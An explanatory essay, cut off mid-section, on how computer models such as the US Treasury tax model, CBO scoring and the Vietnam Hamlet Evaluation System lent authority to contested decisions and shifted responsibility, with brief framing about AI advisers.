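# How computer models have lent authority to contested decisions, and what this means for AI advice

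## How a model can lend authority to a decision

Governments and banks use computer models to help them decide tax rates, health policy and how much financial risk to carry. A model is a set of equations or rules, usually run on a computer, that turns data and assumptions into numbers about the world. People use these numbers to make decisions and to defend them. From the Vietnam War to the COVID-19 pandemic, officials and executives under attack have pointed to a model as the reason for what they did. Legitimation means making a decision acceptable to others by presenting it as the result of a model. A responsibility shift occurs when the blame for a decision, or the duty to answer for it, moves from the people who made it to the model or its builders. Both can now happen with AI advisers, which are AI systems whose recommendations or analysis people use to make decisions.

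### Models, scenarios and predictions

People used models to support contested decisions before computers existed. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated life expectancy in a population with and without variolation, an early and dangerous form of immunisation against smallpox, and strongly recommended the procedure. *Modeling for Policy and Technology Assessment* (Kaminski, Gramelsberger and Scheer, 2023) recounts that Bernoulli at first published only the results, and that the calculations came out in 1766.

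The US Treasury's Personal Income Tax Model was a microsimulation, a type of model that follows individual taxpayers or households. King and Kraemer (1992), in *Models, Facts, and the Policy Process*, suggest that it may have been the most heavily used policy model in the world. It started from a snapshot of 50,000 tax returns. Analysts "aged" the snapshot by adjusting incomes and deductions until the returns matched a projected future population. They then applied a proposed tax law to the aged returns to see how much revenue would change and who would pay. Macroeconometric models instead use totals such as national output and employment, linked by equations that economists fit to past data.

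A scenario is a model run that shows what would follow if stated assumptions held. It becomes a prediction when its users also claim that the assumptions will hold. Suppose a tax model shows a certain revenue on the assumption that incomes grow by 3% a year, and incomes then grow by 1%. If the revenue was offered as a prediction, it was wrong, but if it was offered as a scenario, the model remains untested because the assumption didn't hold. A politician can abuse this distinction by presenting a scenario as a prediction while seeking support, and a modeller can abuse it by calling a failed prediction a scenario afterwards.

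During the pandemic, German researchers simulated the coming load on intensive care units and sent the results every week to the country's public health institute and the health ministry. The scientists involved told Kaminski and colleagues they worried that politicians would read the results like a weather forecast. They had good reason to worry. Kraemer and King (1986), in *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making*, found that US politicians wanted single figures rather than ranges, and wanted to know what will happen rather than what might, because qualifications made their position in a debate less secure.

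### Four uses of a model

People use a model to find something out, to persuade others, to justify what they have already decided, or to avoid blame.

The textbook use of a model is to find something out. An official who does not know what a measure would cost asks for a model run, and might decide differently depending on the result. Analysts ran the Treasury's tax model nearly 1,500 times in 1980, mostly for members of Congress or the administration who wanted to change some part of the tax law. King and Kraemer report that politicians across the political spectrum did this to avoid making fools of themselves, for example by proposing a tax that would cost more to administer than it raised.

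A model is used for persuasion when its user has already taken a position and needs someone else to agree. In the early 1970s, welfare analysts noticed that politicians paid more attention to their simulations once charts showed the beneficiaries by congressional district, so the analysts began to report "winners and losers" in as much geographical detail as they could.

When a model is used to justify a decision, it usually comes after the decision. In 1981 the Reagan administration arrived with a tax and budget programme based on supply-side economics, the theory that lower tax rates stimulate production. Its analysts then promoted a new "supply-side model" from Claremont, California, against the Keynesian models that dominated Washington. Economists on both sides soon dismissed the new model as incomplete and naive. The model came after the programme, which suggests that the administration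 used it as justification, though it also used it to persuade Congress.

Kraemer and King distinguish "policy use" of a model, which improves the information available to decision-makers, from "political use". Under political use they list delaying a decision, confusing an issue, showing only one side of an argument, making a politician seem technically sophisticated, and legitimating a decision made without the model. They leave out blame avoidance, which comes later, when a decision has gone badly and people ask who is responsible. This may be because they were looking at policies still under debate.

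These uses are hard for an outsider to tell apart, because one model run may serve several of them and people's motives are mostly hidden. It helps to compare the dates of the model run and the decision, and to ask whether any result would have changed the decision.

*Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996) argues that private, tacit knowledge works best inside tightly knit groups, while explicit and impersonal reasoning suits large audiences of outsiders. Quantification is impersonal reasoning of this kind. A minister who relies on personal judgement has to ask strangers for trust, but one with a figure can justify the decision by pointing to something that looks independent of that judgement. Kaminski and colleagues note that numbers and pictures tend to hide the uncertainty behind them, so the figure may look more reliable than it is.

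### Models as weapons: the US federal studies

Much of what is known about how officials use models goes back to a question asked in 1977. A West German national laboratory had built a model of student-aid take-up, called BAFPLAN. The model worked technically, but German ministries showed little enthusiasm for it. Researchers at the laboratory asked John King and Kenneth Kraemer, of the University of California, Irvine, why US agencies routinely used policy models when the ministries did not. The researchers suspected that Americans had found a better procedure for introducing models into government.

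Between 1978 and 1981, King, Kraemer and their colleagues studied two kinds of model in depth. The first was the macroeconometric system of a commercial firm, Data Resources, Incorporated (DRI), which was then the most widely used modelling system in the federal government. The second was a pair of closely related microsimulation models, TRIM and MATH, which estimated how changes in welfare programmes would affect households. The team first interviewed the models' builders, who named the users, who in turn named agency heads, politicians and congressional analysts. They also interviewed informed outsiders, typically academics and former builders or users of such models.

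Demand from bureaucrats and politicians decided whether models were used, and better procedures explained little. Supply factors, such as good software, trained staff and energetic salesmanship, made modelling possible but did not ensure that it happened. The clearest example in Kraemer and King is the food stamp programme, which helps poor households buy food. Its caseload rose sharply in 1974 and 1975, and critics in the press, Congress and the White House budget office could attack it with more detailed numbers than the agency in charge had. The agency therefore commissioned surveys and paid for a food stamp module for the MATH model, even though staff needed about two years of training to run MATH independently.

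Accuracy seems to have mattered less than it should have. The big commercial models failed to predict the jump in energy prices in the early 1970s, but agencies kept using them, and nobody made a concerted effort to find out how accurate each one was.

The study is limited because the team chose models that had already succeeded. The evidence that demand matters therefore comes mainly from the histories of those models, not from a comparison with failures. BAFPLAN is a partial exception, but the team examined it only informally. They also caution that two kinds of economic model cannot represent all modelling.

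Within Washington, though, once one agency had a model, its competitors wanted one too. Sometimes they practised "counter-modelling", using a different model from their opponents'. In 1976 the House Agriculture Committee built its own simple forecasting model for food stamps, to avoid a fight over whether MATH had a liberal bias. At other times they practised "accountability modelling", acquiring the same model as a rival agency to check its figures. Jodie Allen, a Labor Department official, summed up the logic as "some numbers beat no numbers every time." The researchers called the contest "datawars".

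King and Kraemer do not think this corrupts modelling. People who build a model have to write down their assumptions, where opponents can attack them. Bluffing is harder, because anyone who adjusts a model for a quick advantage usually gets absurd results elsewhere. Models are also useful for learning what not to do. In Germany, by contrast, powerful technical agencies kept their models out of political fights, and the models had little influence. The benefits depend on opponents having models too, which was expensive. The Congressional Budget Office reportedly spent over $1 million on DRI's services in 1980 alone, and not every group with a stake in a policy could afford that.

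Their own account also includes a counterexample. The Treasury's model correctly forecast that Reagan's tax cuts would reduce revenue, with serious consequences for the deficit. Both parties wanted credit for tax reform, and the forecast made no difference.

### Weizenbaum and the missing author

In datawars, someone takes responsibility for every number, if only by arguing for it. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Joseph Weizenbaum feared a situation in which no one does. Weizenbaum taught computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what its users typed.

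Weizenbaum's argument starts with programs based on explicit theories, such as Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Unless there is a programming error, a user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong result must be disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics. Many government and military programs had no such theory. Teams had patched them together over years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs came into use. Weizenbaum had in mind the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam, where the military also used computers to score the war's progress.

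As a result, Weizenbaum argues, people make decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly, and nobody dares to change the rules because a substantial change would probably break the system. In his view, policy makers still believe they are in charge, but they hand their decisions to a technology they do not understand. He concludes that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'" When his father invoked authority with the words "it is written", Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no such author, so they offered no basis for a challenge.

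The last step of the argument is the weak one. Even if nobody can explain a program's output, an official who relies on it has chosen to do so and is responsible for that choice. Weizenbaum in effect accepts this later in the essay, where he holds computer scientists responsible for their actions "like everyone else" and describes the belief that technology decides for us as a dream from which we must awaken. His argument is therefore best read as a claim about institutions, that complicated programs let people escape responsibility they really have. He names no official who did this, so in 1972 the claim was a hypothesis.

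Abbe Mowshowitz's *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (1977) raises a similar worry that does not depend on programs being mysterious. Large organisations divide a decision into technical tasks, and each specialist then answers only for one task. Mowshowitz recalled that during the Vietnam War the American public heard that foreign policy was too complex for ordinary citizens to judge. Questions about a policy's purpose became questions about technique. But he insisted that moral responsibility is not divided along with technical responsibility. By this argument, even a perfectly transparent model could shift blame if enough people were involved in using it.

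*The Limits of Computation*, a more recent article on ELIZA, argues that Weizenbaum foresaw in this passage how hard it is to contest a computer's decision, and connects his concerns to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such chatbots fit his description of a system without an explicable theory at least as well as the programs of 1972 did.

### When numbers bind the powerful

A model can also constrain the people in power. Before the mid-1970s, the US Congress depended on the president's administration for estimates of what a new law would cost, and presidents could exploit this. According to National Affairs' *Gaming the Congressional Budget Office*, Lyndon Johnson misrepresented the real costs of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to get it through Congress in 1965. The Budget Act of 1974 created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to give Congress the information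 it needed to challenge the executive. Joyce (2024) judges that the office became more influential than even its most optimistic founders imagined.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gained part of its influence from rules. In the early 1990s Congress adopted pay-as-you-go requirements to enforce its deficit-reduction targets. According to The Conversation's *Congress is waiting on the CBO for its Build Back Better report*, members then began asking CBO for unofficial estimates and shelving or rewriting proposals that would cost too much.

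This system constrained President Bill Clinton's health plan, which would have guaranteed health insurance to everyone, required employers to contribute, and limited the growth of premiums. Paul Starr, who had worked on the plan at the White House, wrote in The American Prospect (1994) that when he objected to an assumption in the model CBO would probably use, a colleague replied, "Don't waste your breath." The policy would have to change because CBO would not. Insiders sorted ideas for controlling costs into "scoreable" and "unscoreable", according to whether CBO was likely to credit them with savings, and an unscoreable idea could be dropped before the public heard of it.

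The administration had estimated that its health plan would cut the federal deficit by about $60 billion over 1995–2000. In February 1994, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal* that the plan would instead increase the deficit by more than $70 billion. The largest difference concerned subsidies to employers. CBO expected higher premiums, and the subsidies were extremely sensitive to premiums. It also expected low-wage workers to cluster in the firms that received subsidies, and its method captured more of the variation in wages between firms. But in the same report, CBO described the gap between the two estimates as small compared with the uncertainty, and expected the plan to have almost no effect on the deficit by 2004.

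Little of this caution carried over into the political debate. Clinton, who had praised CBO's forecasting record before Congress a year earlier, now dismissed the finding as a matter for "policy wonks", Time reported. CBO had also decided to count the premiums people paid under the plan in the federal accounts, which made the programme look enormous. The American Prospect's *Number Cruncher in Chief* points out that this ruling did not change the bill itself. Clinton's health secretary called the ruling "devastating". Congress never passed the plan, and Roll Call's *The Budget Act Comes of Age* (2014) lists budget scoring among the reasons it failed.

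An uncertain number can therefore constrain a president, partly because of an accounting convention, and it can also be wrong. The Commonwealth Fund's *Does the Congressional Budget Office Underestimate Savings from Reform* compared CBO's forecasts for three major health reforms, one each from the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s, with actual spending, and found that CBO had substantially underestimated the savings from all three.

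Still, CBO's analysis is very unlike Weizenbaum's authorless machine. It names CBO's director, Robert Reischauer, lists the staff who worked on it, and explains why its figures differ from the administration's. The Los Angeles Times' *CBO Director Fiercely Adheres to Nonpartisan Course* (1994) portrays Reischauer as anxious to favour neither party, and he was troubled by his effect on the debate. By August 1994 the Congressional Research Service (1994) could compare the official estimates with others from consultants and the bank Goldman Sachs.

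King and Kraemer want many models, one for each side of a dispute if possible. Starr agrees for public debate in general but sees a problem in budgeting, where Congress uses the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to constrain itself. This works only if there is one authoritative estimate, because legislators who could choose among several would choose the one that let them do what they wanted.

### Six safeguards

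A safeguard is an institutional rule or practice meant to keep a model from misleading people or to hold decision-makers accountable. Six of them matter for the cases from Vietnam onwards.

- A decision owner is the named person who must answer for a decision and for relying on a model in taking it. The builder of the model is normally somebody else.
- Independent review is a check of the model by people who neither built it nor depend on its result.
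- A rival model is a second model of the same question, which other people have built on different assumptions. When CBO analysed a 1977 welfare reform with the administration's own model, it was checking the administration's figures; it did not have a rival model.
- Published inputs and code let outsiders see the data, the assumptions and the program, and repeat the calculation. Bernoulli's readers could not do this until 1766.
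- Stated uncertainty means that the people who present a result also say how far off it might be. Two common ways of finding out are sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs one or several at a time to see how far the answer moves, and backtesting, which means comparing a model's past forecasts with what then happened.
- A later inquiry able to assign blame is an investigation, by a court, a legislature, a regulator or an appointed commission, that can obtain the records, question the people involved and say publicly who was at fault.

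## The Hamlet Evaluation System and the counting of the enemy in Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no clear front lines, so American leaders could not measure progress by captured territory, as they had in the Second World War. They relied on statistics instead. People often trace this habit to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, who had used statistics to help manage the Army Air Forces in the earlier war. Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, is less sure that McNamara was the cause. The military happily supplied the figures, and its briefings stayed heavily statistical long after he left.

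Many of the figures measured American and South Vietnamese effort rather than its results. In 1964, for example, US advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. According to a Vietnamese naval officer whom Moïse cites, the patrols then went where there were the most fishing boats to search, even if they were more likely to find insurgents elsewhere.

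Military planners used a computer's rating of each hamlet's security to help decide where aircraft would drop bombs, and officials cited counts of enemy soldiers to support the claim that the United States was winning.

### How the computer rated a hamlet

In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which graded the security of hamlets, the small rural settlements that made up villages. Grades ran from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), with a separate category for hamlets controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south. At first, American district advisers chose the grades by their own judgement. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that two studies in 1968 found these grades did not always match actual conditions. The United States therefore hired a defence consulting firm to design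 a more objective measure.

Under the revised system, the advisers answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy. They and their subordinates worked with South Vietnamese officials, who visited the hamlets and interviewed residents. Most of the questions fed into 19 "submodels", and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a rating.

1. For each submodel, the program started from a flat prior, which means that it gave the hamlet the same 20% chance of belonging to each of the five classes.
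2. It updated these chances with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A table held the probability of each possible answer in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on. The program multiplied the chance of each class by the probability of the adviser's answer in that class, rescaled the results so that they added up to 100%, and went on to the next question.
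3. It gave five points to class A, four to B, three to C, two to D and one to E, and averaged the points using the final probabilities as weights. This produced a score from 1 to 5, which the program rounded to the nearest whole number.
4. It merged the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one was left. When it merged two scores, it took their average and rounded down. The rules for merging three were more complicated and did not treat the three scores alike.

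Suppose, with invented figures, that an adviser reports no armed insurgents, and that the probability of this answer is 80% in an A hamlet, 60% in a B, 40% in a C, 15% in a D and 5% in an E. If the five grades start out equally likely, the answer gives the hamlet a 40% chance of being an A, a 30% chance of being a B, and a score just under 4. A second answer with the same probabilities raises the score to 4.36, and a third raises it to 4.55, which rounds to 5 instead of 4.

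This calculation treats each answer as independent evidence, so if three questions ask about much the same thing, the program counts it three times. Some overlap was likely, since RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* traced about 95% of the variance that its items had in common to two factors, security and development.

Rounding before merging also meant that a small difference in scores could change a hamlet's grade. Dell and Querubin give a simplified example with only two submodels. One hamlet scores 4.7 and 4.49, which round to 5 and 4. The program rounds their average, 4.5, down to 4, so the hamlet is a B. Another hamlet scores 4.7 and 4.50, which both round to 5, so it is an A. If the program had averaged the unrounded scores, both hamlets would have scored about 4.6 and been A's.

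The probabilities in the tables came from people's guesses. For one submodel, the designers sent field officers a survey telling them they had been selected to help with "the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely. The designers threw out those more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. The same question could have different probabilities in different submodels. A simple sensitivity analysis, rerunning the program with different officers' tables, would have shown how many hamlets changed letter. But military planners received each rating as a single whole number, with no range around it.

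The exact cutoffs between letter grades were arbitrary, but Dell and Querubin find that large changes in the score went along with real changes in security.

The system was also less mysterious than the programs Weizenbaum worried about, since its designers had written down its rules. But the military classified the probabilities, and the advisers who answered the questions did not know them. Dell and Querubin could reconstruct the scores only because they found the tables among uncatalogued papers at an army base in Washington, and because a lawsuit involving IBM had saved the data tapes from likely destruction.

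### An accidental experiment with bombs

The rating began as a measure of progress, but air force planners also used it to choose targets. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence. Corps commanders planned most of these in advance, under a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions before they could allocate a flight, but the military cut this procedure down as the air war grew. Hamlet security was one of several things planners considered, along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops.

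Because of the rounding, Dell and Querubin could treat the ratings as a natural experiment, in which something close to chance decides who receives a treatment. Hamlets just below and just above a threshold were nearly identical but got different letter ratings. If the hamlets just below it received more bombs and later fared worse, the bombing is the likely cause. The study compares about 12,000 hamlets, each when it first came near a threshold.

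Hamlets just below a threshold received more fire in the next quarter than those just above it. The share of months with a strike near an inhabited area was 5.4 percentage points higher, against an average of 28%. The strike records include artillery as well as aircraft, but the score had no visible effect on where ground troops operated, so the study attributes the difference mainly to air strikes.

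The 1969 scores provide a useful check. The revised system was then in a trial phase, and the military did not circulate the scores the computer calculated. Hamlets just below a threshold in 1969 received no more strikes afterwards than hamlets just above it. If some hidden difference between the two groups had caused the extra strikes, it should have done so in 1969 as well.

The table shows the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount of bombing, over the period until US forces withdrew.

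| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Village government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
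| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

The increase in guerrilla squads is the most telling result because the squads consisted of local people, so fighters moving in from elsewhere could not explain the increase. The study's preferred explanation is that bombs often hit civilians, whose relatives and neighbours then had a reason to join or help the insurgents. Half of the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target.

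These estimates have weaknesses. Crossing a threshold changed the amount of bombing by only about five percentage points, and the figures in the table scale that difference up to the average level of bombing. Some of them are noisy. They also apply only to places that planners bombed because of the rating. Planners would have bombed important targets on which they had good intelligence whatever the rating, and those strikes may have worked better.

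Another objection is that the outcomes come largely from the same advisers' questionnaires, and an adviser might have reported more Viet Cong activity to justify the bombing. Dell and Querubin answer this with other sources. Separate military records show more US operations near the bombed hamlets over time, and in opinion surveys, residents of hamlets just below a threshold reported more Viet Cong terrorism. The results also look similar in the year after the Americans left, when only the South Vietnamese were collecting the data, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on American advisers' motives.

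Bombing also made a hamlet less secure. When advisers reported this in the next quarter's answers, the hamlet's score fell, which made further bombing more likely. An adviser who honestly reported new guerrillas therefore helped bring more bombing to the hamlet. The military had both the answers and the tables, so it could in principle have discovered this pattern at the time by comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold. But the computer neither printed nor saved the unrounded scores, and planners saw only that the hamlet's rounded score had fallen.

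### The published ratings

The ratings also served as a public measure of how the war was going. The hamlet counts below come from Moïse. The last column adds the shares of A, B and C, the categories that represented reasonable government control.

| Date | A | B | C | D | E | Viet Cong | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 156 | 1,522 | 3,022 | 2,347 | 903 | 3,880 | 40% |
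| January 1968 | 239 | 1,764 | 3,328 | 2,239 | 438 | 3,838 | 45% |
| May 1968 | 179 | 1,361 | 3,139 | 2,416 | 466 | 4,002 | 40% |
| January 1969 | 265 | 2,331 | 4,255 | 1,396 | 250 | 2,850 | 60% |
| January 1970 | 440 | 5,613 | 3,121 | 1,471 | 96 | 599 | 81% |

Some of this improvement was probably real. The ratings fell in early 1968 after the Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, so the system could record setbacks. Moïse believes that the government made huge gains in the countryside in 1969, and that the hamlet ratings were probably more realistic than the military's counts of enemy dead or its estimates of enemy strength.

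The ratings were still too high, mainly because American and Vietnamese officers could influence the ratings of their own areas, and their careers went better if those areas seemed to be improving. David Donovan, who served in Vietnam and later wrote a memoir, recalled overworked advisers who filled in the forms hastily, left them to subordinates, and raised the scores over time to show progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that this was the general pattern, because scores tended to get worse during the years they studied. But those years begin in 1970, after the largest published gains.

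Missing hamlets pushed the ratings up too. If the Viet Cong controlled a community completely, the South Vietnamese government might not recognise it as a hamlet, and so leave it out of the count. The Americans found and added hundreds of these hamlets during 1967. The table also leaves out hamlets in the category "Other", most of which had probably not been evaluated. There were 1,668 of them in January 1969, and including them lowers the share under reasonable control that month from 60% to 53%.

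The 1970 figures date from about the time the military began to circulate the revised scores, so part of the jump from 1969 may come from the change of method. Fewer than 4% of hamlets were in category A, but a C already counted as success. That scale suited the government's policy of "fast-and-thin" pacification, which spread a superficial presence over as many hamlets as possible before strengthening the government's hold on any of them.

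Officials could also report the share of the population under government control, which looked better than the share of hamlets. In January 1967 the A, B and C hamlets made up 40% of the total but held 55% of the people. Moïse attributes this partly to the fact that almost everyone had fled some Viet Cong areas, mainly to escape American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling. Bombing could therefore improve this statistic by emptying hamlets the government did not control.

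### Counting the enemy

Senior officials were pressing for good numbers well before the hamlet ratings. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau issued a memorandum, in effect an independent review, that used the kind of statistics McNamara treated as authoritative to argue that the war was going badly. McNamara was furious, and asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, to make sure that nothing like it happened again. The *Conclusion* of *"I Made Mistakes"*, a history otherwise sympathetic to McNamara, accepts that he could ignore or suppress negative reports from the field at this time.

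By December McNamara was admitting that the war was going badly, and he stopped pressing for statistics that showed progress. General Paul Harkins, who led the US military command in Vietnam, kept pressing for them until he left in June 1964.

His successor, General William Westmoreland, pursued a strategy of attrition, based on a very simple model in which the enemy's strength shrinks whenever it loses more soldiers than it gains through recruitment and arrivals from North Vietnam. At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Rusk made inflicting losses at that rate one of Westmoreland's goals. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) points out that they also told Westmoreland to bring more of the population into secure areas, and argues that historians are wrong to say the army simply counted bodies. But Westmoreland thought attrition had to come first.

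To know whether attrition was working, the command needed to know the enemy's losses and strength. It estimated losses mainly from the "body count" of enemy dead on the battlefield. For every 100 known dead, it added 28 (35 by 1967) who it assumed had later died of their wounds or been permanently disabled. Officers who reported low counts damaged their chances of promotion, so many counted dead civilians as soldiers or made numbers up. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, said that when he told callers he did not know the count, they told him to invent one.

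The body count also gave soldiers a reason to kill civilians. Dell and Querubin cite a 1970 internal report in which the army's general counsel saw "a certain inescapable logic" in the charge that the body count encouraged troops to break the rules of engagement.

The total may still have been close to correct. Moïse argues that bombs, shells and disease killed so many communist soldiers out of sight that the uncounted dead at least roughly balanced the invented ones. But a total that is right because two large errors cancel out is of little use to a commander judging whether a particular operation worked.

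The figures for enemy strength were worse. The command regularly published an "order of battle", a list of enemy forces and their size. In January 1966 it included 103,573 guerrillas and militia and 39,175 "political" personnel. The political figure did not change until October 1967, and the figure for guerrillas and militia changed only once before then, rising to 112,760 in May 1966. These numbers were based on so little study that Moïse thinks they did not even deserve to be called guesses. Yet the command added them to its much better figures for regular troops and gave the total to the press.

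By early 1967 analysts at the US military command in Vietnam knew that its estimate of enemy strength was too low. In May the command's intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, was ready to roughly double the figure for political cadres and to raise the figures for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react.

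The dispute continued at a series of conferences that summer, where the CIA argued for higher numbers. The military's analysts, under pressure from their commanders, presented figures they believed were unrealistically low. But even the lowest figures they could defend implied a total well over 400,000. The official total, which journalists already had, was 297,000. McChristian's successor, Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept anything above "the current strength figure carried by the press."

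The command solved the problem by changing what it counted. Westmoreland and his deputy, Creighton Abrams, suggested leaving out the militias, and the command dropped both the militias and the political personnel from the October 1967 total. The published total fell by about 60,000 in a month, to 235,852, even though the figures for guerrillas and support troops had risen significantly.

Soon even the count of regular soldiers came under pressure. When the Tet Offensive began at the end of January 1968, the order of battle listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the south. By July the officers responsible had revised the January figure to 93,501. Moïse thinks that if they had acknowledged the build-up in January, warnings of an offensive might have been taken more seriously.

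At the Congressional Budget Office, publishing an estimate made it harder for politicians to manipulate. In Vietnam, publication made a bad number too embarrassing to correct. The difference probably arose because the budget office had no stake in the policies it costed, whereas Westmoreland's command was reporting on its own success. The CIA privately supplied a rival estimate but could not make the command adopt it.

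### The Pentagon's own doubters

McNamara's "whiz kids", young analysts many of whom came from the RAND Corporation, worked mainly in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office under the economist Alain Enthoven. The office's technical role kept it out of the major decisions on the war, according to a book that Enthoven and a colleague, Wayne Smith, wrote after they had left. Their account, summarised in Barrett's Time review, *Too Little McNamara?*, contradicts the common story that the whiz kids ran the war by computer. It also says that when Enthoven offered informal studies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, dismissed them. One study found that even if the inflated body counts were correct, the enemy had enough men to fight on for years. Another found that North Vietnam was replacing what American bombs destroyed with less strain than Washington had expected.

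Former officials have an obvious reason to say such things about a lost war, but Enthoven had said something similar before leaving office. In a December 1968 interview (*Oral History Transcript*, Enthoven 1968), he described his work as planning the forces the country would need several years ahead. He called analysis "the servant of judgment" and said it hardly came into military operations. He thought the Pentagon's disappointments had mostly come from too little analysis.

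The office's wartime writing is better evidence. From January 1967 to January 1972 it produced fifty issues of a *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*, and *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints every article. The articles confirm that the office criticized the strategy of attrition while the military was pursuing it.

A May 1967 article examined 56 firefights from the previous year. In 37 of them the enemy had ambushed or attacked American troops, and in another seven the Americans had unexpectedly run into a concealed enemy position. The article also used the army's reports on 77 operations to examine who had sought the fight in which each enemy soldier was killed or captured. The enemy had sought it in 62% of the cases where this could be determined. The article concluded that the enemy largely controlled its own losses and could fight less if they became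 too heavy, so the United States could not win by attrition without changing its tactics.

This evidence had gaps, because the army's reports were detailed enough to classify only 38% of the enemy casualties. But the army's own study of a different set of battles had found that the enemy started 88% of the fights. In September 1968 the office tested the idea another way and found that deaths on both sides rose and fell with the number of enemy attacks, and hardly at all with the pace of allied operations. It estimated that the enemy could go on for at least three more years at the loss rates of early 1968.

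The office also let others check its work. Each month it sent about 350 copies of its publication to readers including the White House, the CIA and the commanders in Vietnam, and it printed the army's rebuttals. In a survey of November 1968, 52 of 55 recipients called the publication useful. The doubts therefore reached powerful people, but each issue carried a notice on its first page that it was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect the secretary of defence's views. Nobody had to reply or explain why they were continuing despite the doubts.

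The wartime record supports most of the office's account, with some qualifications. The series began in 1967, almost two years after American combat troops arrived and nearly a year after the Honolulu summit, so the office was criticising a strategy already in place. Enthoven also took some part in the war effort. In 1966 he flew to Hawaii about once a month to help ensure that the forces in Vietnam did not run short of bombs. In 1967 he had lunch with President Lyndon Johnson, who asked why intellectuals disliked him. Enthoven replied that the problem was mainly Vietnam and that Johnson should explain the war better to the public. He does not mention raising his office's doubts about attrition.

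Historians also disagree about the office. The idea of attrition seems to have come from the military. The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans, traces it to a plan that General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, requested in July 1965 from a team under General Andrew Goodpaster. The CIA, not the office, developed the original hamlet rating system, which it based on a Marine Corps scheme.

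*Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014) is more critical. It groups the office's reports with the body count and the hamlet ratings as McNamara's three main ways of assessing the war, and finds that this approach ignored context and was highly unreliable. The criticism is partly fair, since the May 1967 article itself relied on body counts and one reader in Saigon asked the office for "fewer simplistic constructs". But grouping the three is misleading, because the reports gave officials a reason to distrust the strategy that the body count was supposed to justify.

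### Who was held responsible

McNamara got most of the public blame, and in private he accepted some of it. According to a colleague's diary, he said "the mistakes I made are not the ones they say I made." He had come to believe that the United States should never have taken on a combat role. As early as December 1965, when Johnson asked him whether there was "no sure victory" by military means, McNamara agreed and said they had been too optimistic.

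The *Conclusion* uses such evidence to shift much of the responsibility for the strategy to the State Department and the White House. That seems reasonable for the strategy, but it does less to excuse the numbers. Until 1968 McNamara's department budgeted on the assumption that the war would end by June, and Congress saw the full expected cost only when the department dropped this assumption. McNamara doubted that victory was certain, so he can hardly have thought of the June date as a forecast.

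The officers who had distorted the counts did well. Westmoreland became the army's chief of staff, and Schwarzkopf made his admission in 1991, when he was a national hero. Gains Hawkins, one of the analysts who had defended the low estimates of enemy strength, published his account, "Being Ordered to Lie", in 1982. One general called the body count "totally worthless" in a survey of generals who had served in Vietnam, but by then saying so did him no harm.

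It is harder to say who should have been held accountable for bombing hamlets based on a rounded score. Advisers supplied the answers, field officers supplied the probabilities, a consulting firm supplied the formula, and corps commanders planned most of the strikes. A commander may have been responsible for each strike, but no named person had to answer for relying on the score. The evidence that the bombing had helped the Viet Cong appeared in 2017, more than forty years after the war.

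Mushen and Schroden write that by the end of the war, defence leaders had dismissed the whole effort to assess progress as invalid and useless. The military largely went back to its pre-Vietnam methods, which were bomb damage reports and the commander's own estimate of how things were going.

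## The Limits to Growth and the world models of the 1970s

The world models of the 1970s were much more public than the rating that planners relied on in Vietnam, whose tables the military kept secret. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used a computer model called World3 to argue that growth in population and industry would end within a century, most probably in a sudden decline. The book sold millions of copies and economists attacked it fiercely, but it is hard to find a government decision that it changed.

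### How the Club of Rome got its model

The Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, scientists and economists, commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist, had brought the group together in 1968. Its members thought the world's problems had become too entangled for existing institutions to handle. The Volkswagen Foundation turned down the Club's first proposal for a world model because the method was too vague, according to *The World in a Machine* (Edwards, 2000).

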